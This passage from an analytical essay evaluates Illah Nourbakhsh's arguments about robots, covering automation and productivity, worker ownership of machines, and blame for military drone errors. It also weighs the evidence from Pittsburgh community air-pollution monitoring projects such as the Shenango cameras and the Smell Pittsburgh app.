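Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, doubted that there was a robot revolution. His essay *Same as It Ever Was* appeared in the same 2015 issue of Foreign Affairs as Nourbakhsh's. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, fewer workers would be producing the same output, so output per worker would be rising fast. Wolf pointed out that it wasn't rising fast, using figures from the economist Robert Gordon. The blog post *Evaluating the Future—and Managing It* (2015) quotes these figures, which show that American output per worker grew by 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972 but by only 1.3% from 2004 to 2012.

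This is a good test, and Nourbakhsh doesn't address it in his 2015 essay. He could have answered that displaced workers often move to less productive jobs, which would hold down average productivity even as robots spread. That is possible, but it makes his theory harder to check, since both fast and slow productivity growth would then be compatible with it.

Wolf was writing before today's AI, so his low opinion of the technology is out of date, but anyone can still run the test. Nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is well above the rate Wolf complained about, though slightly below Gordon's figure for the years before 1972. The two series may not measure quite the same thing, and one year isn't a trend. In manufacturing, where one would expect robots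 to matter most, productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in that quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). If technology explains the recent growth, software probably contributed more than Baxter's successors did.

Wolf conceded a lot on inequality, writing that the information age "must, to some extent, have caused" stagnant incomes and the shift from labour to capital, even though it had done little for growth. He and Nourbakhsh therefore disagreed much more about how much the technology could do than about who was benefiting from it. Wolf also insisted that the outcome depends on institutions and suggested that the state could take an automatic share of the income from the property it protects.

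### Who should own the robots

Freeman argues that workers should own part of the machines, because a robot's effect on them depends on who owns it. He asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job just as well as they can and earn the same pay. If they own the robot, they keep their income and get their time back, but if somebody else owns it, they have to look for a new job at lower pay.

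He lists several ways to spread ownership, including pension funds that hold shares, but prefers schemes that give workers a stake in their own employer through share trusts, stock options or profit-sharing. He writes that firms that do this also tend to perform better, because people work harder and smarter. He doubts that unions or redistribution will be enough, since unions have weakened almost everywhere and governments are short of money.

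In the invented example, a modest change in ownership would return the richest tenth to 46% of all income after labour's share has dropped to 50%. Their part of capital income would have to fall from 70% to 62%.

Achieving this is harder. Freeman reports that about half of American employees already receive some pay through profit-sharing, options or shares, yet labour's share of income has since reached a record low and the bottom half of households own almost nothing, so most of these stakes must be very small. Workers who hold shares in their own employer can also lose their job and their savings at the same time. People without a job get nothing from the scheme, whereas Wolf's idea could cover them. Since many of these schemes rely on tax breaks, Freeman's pessimism about politics should also apply to his own proposal.

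A stake in the profits doesn't necessarily give workers a say. A clerk with a few shares in a supermarket would get a slightly larger dividend when it installed self-checkouts, but would have no more control over the decision to install them. For someone concerned mainly with power, the votes attached to the shares matter at least as much as the income.

Nourbakhsh offered nothing comparable in his essays of 2013 to 2015, although he had named the problem after ownership. In the 2013 essay, he called for "explicit policy changes" without specifying any and suggested that people start by talking about robots over dinner. His 2015 remedies would not change ownership. Community robotics comes closest, but its machines are mostly sensors, which produce information, not income that could replace a wage.

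## Who answers for the machine: military robots and pollution monitoring

Nourbakhsh thought someone harmed by a military robot might be unable to find anyone to blame. A worker who loses a job to a robot at least knows which company made the decision.

In 2014, Nourbakhsh raised concerns about the military uses of robots built for a rescue contest. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had set up the contest after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. According to Connecticut Public's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame*, an NPR story, sixteen teams competed in Miami to build a robot that could open doors, move debris, turn a valve and drive an ordinary car. Nourbakhsh accepted that such a robot could do good, but pointed out that a robot able to drive, climb a ladder and work a jackhammer "can manipulate an AK-47" and operate conventional military machines.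 Technology that is built for a civilian purpose but can also serve a military one is called dual-use.

He is right about the robot, but the argument is too broad. Hands that can use a jackhammer can also use a rifle, whoever paid for them, so the same objection applies to a robot built for a hospital. Engineers need a criterion besides dual use to decide which robots not to build.

### The wrong face

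Nourbakhsh also thought DARPA was pushing engineers towards machines that make complex decisions quickly and independently. He asked NPR's audience to imagine a drone that compares faces on the ground with a kill list and makes a mistake. The programmer, the manufacturer and the commander who launched the drone could all be responsible.

Some made-up figures show how easily this could happen. Suppose the drone scans 50,000 faces, one of them on the list, and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000. It will produce about five false matches and at most one true one. A commander who knew this and let the drone fire on every match would plainly be to blame. But perhaps the programmer tuned the software on clear photographs, the manufacturer tested it in good weather, and the commander trusted the test. Each could then give a fairly reasonable account of their own part.

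In a passage of *Robot Futures* that Horning quotes, Nourbakhsh had argued more generally that new products involve more people, more software and more complicated controls, so errors become harder to understand, with "no one ever directly or solely responsible". Horning added that people would come to treat such failures like natural disasters, which nobody could have prevented.

The word "solely" matters a lot because several people can share the blame for a collapsed bridge without any of them escaping it, and courts often divide damages this way. Complexity makes it expensive to find out who did what, but responsibility disappears only if nobody has to investigate.

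Nourbakhsh's 2015 example of a household robot that learns from its owner and then injures someone is easier to deal with than a drone strike, because a law could make the manufacturer pay. The family of someone killed by a drone abroad usually has little chance of suing the military responsible, which also holds the records. Naming one officer, before launch, to answer for every match would help. The military could also stop its weapons from learning after their final test, so that the officer approves the same software that later flies.

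### Refusing defence money

Nourbakhsh himself chose not to work on military robots. In the radio interview that CBS News reported, he said his lab wanted to build technology that people would use, not spend its time on a "killing machine that we hope nobody ever has to use". For moral reasons, he also did not want to help create something that can kill a human being. He said he respected people whose defence projects improve lives, especially in the long term.

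Fukushima is a good argument for accepting DARPA's money to build robots. Fear of radiation kept workers from acting sooner, and three of the plant's six reactors melted down. Brian Gerkey of the Open Source Robotics Foundation told NPR there was good evidence that a robot able to open doors and valves could have averted much of the disaster. DARPA also helped create the Internet, which Nourbakhsh's pollution projects rely on. And if every scrupulous researcher refused the money, less scrupulous ones might build the same robots.

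Against this, Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019), in *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think*, gave their fellow roboticists five reasons to be careful about funders. Taking money can cause a scandal, draw researchers into wrongdoing, harm their reputation, influence their work, or make the funder look respectable. Their military example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google, which worked on it, said its software only flagged images for people to review, but several thousand employees protested. Human review, which is also the obvious answer to Nourbakhsh's kill-list question, protects people only if the reviewer has the time and authority to overrule the machine's output.

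Influence is probably the best of the five reasons for Nourbakhsh's position. Bretl and colleagues cite evidence that a civilian National Science Foundation programme changed who roboticists worked with and where they published, and they see no reason why military agencies would be different. Refusing defence money won't stop an army from using a lab's published software, but it does affect what the lab works on. The money Nourbakhsh accepted also affected what his lab worked on. Much of it came from local foundations, including the Heinz Endowments, which supported the lab's work on air pollution.

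### The cameras at Shenango

That work is the best-documented example of community robotics, in which residents choose what the machines are for. *Why we need to use robots to empower people*, which summarizes a 2015 talk by Nourbakhsh, describes robots as "raw materials" from which people can create a new society.

Some 70,000 people near Pittsburgh lived with pollution from the Shenango coke works, a plant on an island in the Ohio River that made fuel for the steel industry. Residents had formed a group called Allegheny County Clean Air Now (ACCAN). They were already filing petitions and reporting smells when Nourbakhsh's CREATE Lab began attending their monthly meetings, but they struggled to tell regulators exactly when smoke had escaped and what it had done. Hsu, Dille and colleagues (2017), in *Community-Empowered Air Quality Monitoring System*, describe what the lab built with them,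 starting in January 2015:

- A camera at a volunteer's home photographed the plant every five seconds, and a website turned the pictures into video that residents could search.
- Residents rated smells from 1 to 5 on an online form.
- Six sensors, at places volunteers offered, measured fine particles every minute. The county's station reported only once an hour.
- Software counted the pixels that looked like smoke in each daytime picture and made short animations of likely leaks.
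- A map showed the speed and direction of the wind.

Each kind of data makes up for a weakness in the others. People can't identify a factory from a smell alone, or tell from a picture of smoke whether anyone breathed it. A resident who smelled sulphur could check whether the plant had just leaked, whether the wind was blowing towards the house and whether the nearest sensor's reading had jumped. Residents still had to make the connection by eye, because the researchers hadn't yet tested statistically how closely smoke and sensor readings were related.

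For the sensors, the paper cites earlier work that Nourbakhsh co-wrote on a low-cost particle counter. Carnegie Mellon University's page lists him as chairman of Airviz, the home air quality company, and of the Southwestern Pennsylvania Environmental Health Project, so he may gain, financially or otherwise, if more people measure their air. There's no sign that this distorted the results, but the lab evaluated its own system, and an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

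In November 2015, ACCAN met officials from the county health department and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in a church and projected hundreds of the animations on a large screen. A senior EPA official called what the video showed "totally unacceptable". The agency agreed to keep reviewing whether the plant was complying with a 2012 legal settlement. A month later, the owner announced that the plant would close.

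### Why the plant closed

Some residents believed that the pictures had closed it. One told the researchers that without them it "may have taken years".

The plant's owner, DTE Energy, blamed the closure on a downturn in the steel industry. Aupperlee reported in *DTE will shut down Shenango coke plant near Pittsburgh in mid-January* that the main customer, AK Steel, was shutting down the furnace that burned Shenango's coke. According to the local radio station WESA, the plant had six buyers in 2012, two in 2015 and finally none. The Department of Labor found in its *Notice of Revised Determination on Reconsideration* (2017) that lost business with one customer had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. The department was deciding whether the workers qualified for aid, so it didn't need to ask whether the campaign had also contributed.

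A plant without customers would probably have closed even without the cameras, but the campaign may still have made a small difference. DTE had planned to spend another $41 million on the plant by 2018, and an owner who expects trouble from regulators has less reason to spend it. *Health and economic benefits of energy, urban planning, and food interventions* credits both community pressure and the decline of steel with hastening the shutdown. It also reports 6,744 fewer emergency visits for heart and circulatory problems in the three years after it, so the closure seems to have done a lot of good.

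It is also unclear how much regulators learned from the animations. Shenango Inc. (2012) announced a settlement with federal, state and county regulators over violations dating from a notice issued in 2006. DTE agreed to pay $1.75 million in 2012, and another settlement followed in 2014. Officials had known for years that the plant broke the rules, so at most the animations made it harder for them to tolerate this publicly.

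Hsu and colleagues admit that it's hard to prove what caused a policy change, so they measured attitudes instead. They got 18 usable survey responses from a mailing list of 83 people. On a five-point scale, respondents' belief that the group could reach its goal rose by about half a point, and so did their sense of community. Their awareness of the problem didn't clearly change, perhaps because it was already high.

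This evidence is weak, partly because of the numbers. Some answers mention the closure, so at least those respondents were recalling their earlier doubts after they had won. Winning would make most people more confident, with or without a website. *CleanAirNowKC* (2021), a paper on a similar project in Kansas City, also criticises the evaluation for relying on a few well-educated people.

### From smell reports to enforcement

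The lab's next project reached many more people. *Smell Pittsburgh* (Cross, Dille and colleagues, 2019) describes a phone app that lets anyone in the city rate a smell, puts the report on a public map and sends it to the county health department. In 2017 the app collected 8,720 reports. The department had received 796 complaints the year before, and 45% of those didn't include a location.

The researchers also trained a model on the reports and on readings from twelve government monitoring stations to predict bad smells over the next eight hours. In tests, 87% of its warnings were right, but it predicted only 59% of the smelly periods. Using a simpler model, the researchers linked about 30% of these periods to a combination of wind and hydrogen sulphide, a gas that smells of rotten eggs.

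The app sends the warnings as notifications, which ask people to "keep a nose out". In the two hours after a correct warning, users sent about three times as many reports as in similar periods the model had missed, after adjustment for factors like the day of the week, the time of day and pollution levels. The warned periods may simply have smelled worse. But if the warnings prompt reports, a regulator or a company's lawyer could fairly object that later reports are no longer independent evidence that a warning was right. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and that people who install the app are already worried about pollution. Withholding warnings from some users at random would have settled the question, but they considered it unethical.

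In July 2018, campaigners took a 230-foot paper scroll of more than 11,000 smell complaints to a county Board of Health meeting. The department's deputy director promised a "more stringent standard" for every part of the coke plants' operation. Cross and colleagues conclude that the app "rebalanced the power relationships" between residents and regulators.

On Christmas Eve 2018, a fire damaged the pollution controls at the Clairton coke works, the largest in the United States. According to *Impact of a Large Fire and Subsequent Pollution Control Failure*, the plant kept producing at its usual capacity for months without them. In February 2019 it received an order to cut emissions within 30 days. It appealed, and the new deadline fell after the repairs were due to finish.

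The Group Against Smog and Pollution (GASP) is a local campaign group that has worked with the lab. In November 2026, its *Stench, H2S Violations Return to Mon Valley* (2026) reported new hydrogen sulphide violations around Clairton and called on the county to act. According to GASP's *Allegheny County’s Latest Air Quality Violations* (2026), the county had not updated its public list of enforcement actions since December 2025, so the group now files a public records request every month to learn about them.

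Smell Pittsburgh is still running, but the county no longer gets each report as it arrives. Since December 2021, according to CMU CREATE Lab's *Smell Pittsburgh*, the lab has sent the reports in bulk at the end of the day, with a geographical analysis. The daily batch may be easier for officials to use, but an inspector can't investigate a smell that has already dispersed. One early user asked "why bother?" after filing dozens of reports without hearing from the department.

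Pittsburgh residents have plenty of evidence of pollution and know whom to blame, but they can't make anyone act on it. This is almost the opposite of the problem with the drone, where the military has the evidence about a wrong match and can keep it from the victim's family.

### Whose community?

Horning suspected that community robotics would mean paternalistic scientists deciding what communities need. The lab's third project, *Project RISE*, gives this suspicion some support. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2020) wanted to train a better smoke detector, so they asked volunteers to mark which of 12,567 short video clips of industrial plants showed smoke. Whenever researchers and volunteers disagreed about a clip, the project used the researchers' answer.

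| Project | Who took part | Most active people | What residents shaped | Where the data went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenango | 141 people viewed smoke animations | 32 made their own | The goal, and how the smoke detector worked | The lab's servers, shown on a website |
| Smell Pittsburgh | 6,670 users by June 2019 | 9% sent 56% of reports | The rating scale and questions | The county, and a public download |
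| Project RISE | 60 volunteers | 7 did 86% of the volunteers' accepted work | The labels, unless researchers overruled them | A public dataset |

Project RISE also used unpaid work of the kind Nourbakhsh had criticised as digital labour. In a side test, 14 online workers paid $15 an hour labelled 720 clips in about 12 hours, roughly as accurately as the volunteers, so the lab could have bought the labels. The researchers reply that paying strangers would not have built a group of informed residents who could campaign. The volunteers also knew what their work was for and could use the results, unlike somebody tapping a heart on Pandora.

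Nourbakhsh and his co-authors later conceded much of Horning's point in *Empowering Local Communities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Hsu, Huang et al., 2021). They write that researchers usually have more authority and money than residents, and that many residents said scientists treated them as experimental subjects. Researchers need publishable papers, for which a prototype may be enough, while residents need reliable equipment and quick results.

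The best answer to the charge of paternalism comes from Shenango. ACCAN existed before the lab arrived and had already chosen its goal. Residents also decided which parts of the picture the software should search, and that it should miss some smoke rather than raise more false alarms. That choice makes sense because any false accusation could hurt their credibility. The people a drone scans have no say in how often it may be wrong about them.

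Horning's second objection is harder to answer. He wrote that society is "always fractious" and that robots would become proxies in its power struggles without ending them. The reactions to Shenango's closure fit his view. An ACCAN founder with heart disease called the closure an "early Christmas present", while the county's chief executive, Rich Fitzgerald, refused to see it as a benefit to public health and asked what the 173 workers and their families would do. TribLIVE interviewed one worker on his last day, after more than 39 years at the plant.

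The lab never claimed to be neutral, however. The Shenango paper calls its approach "adversarial design", meaning that the system was meant to help residents challenge the company and the government rather than bring everyone to agreement. The lab thus accepted Horning's picture of society and sided with the residents.

But the 2021 paper's definition of a community seems to leave out some of the people affected. It defines a community as people who are affected by an issue and dedicated to getting it recognised and resolved. A coke worker who wanted the plant to stay open would hardly fit that definition. Nor might a poor family nearby with more urgent worries than smoke, a possibility the RISE paper mentions. In practice, the campaigners among the residents choose what the machines are for. They may well have been right, given how many people breathed the smoke. If so, it was because of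 the harm the smoke did, which elected officials still had to weigh against the jobs.

### The forecast for 2035

In 2014, Nourbakhsh predicted that by 2035 cheap sensors, networks and processors would give communities as much power to collect and use data as governments and companies have. As of 2026, his forecast looks about half right.

Residents can now record what reaches them at least as well as the county can. Smell Pittsburgh's first full year showed this for smells, and GASP's page *How's the air today?* lists the app and a network of private sensors beside the official readings. Government monitoring has also improved. *NASA's TEMPO satellite enables better monitoring of bad air days* (Gewin, 2026) describes an instrument 22,000 miles up that tracks pollution across a continent in near real time. Residents couldn't have launched such an instrument themselves, though they may be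 able to use its data.

Their own equipment also depends on larger institutions. For Project RISE, the lab installed ten cameras at about $2,000 each, which produced some 600 gigabytes of data a day. The university stored the data, and foundations helped to pay. According to the 2021 paper, ordinary research grants rarely cover the engineers who keep such systems running. If the lab lost interest or funding, residents would lose much of their ability to collect data.

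Companies also know what happens inside their plants, an advantage that cheap sensors can't remove. The RISE researchers couldn't even get the plants' working schedules, which would have helped them predict when smoke was likely. A law requiring plants to publish their emissions readings in real time would probably do more to make Nourbakhsh's forecast come true than pointing another hundred cameras at the chimneys.
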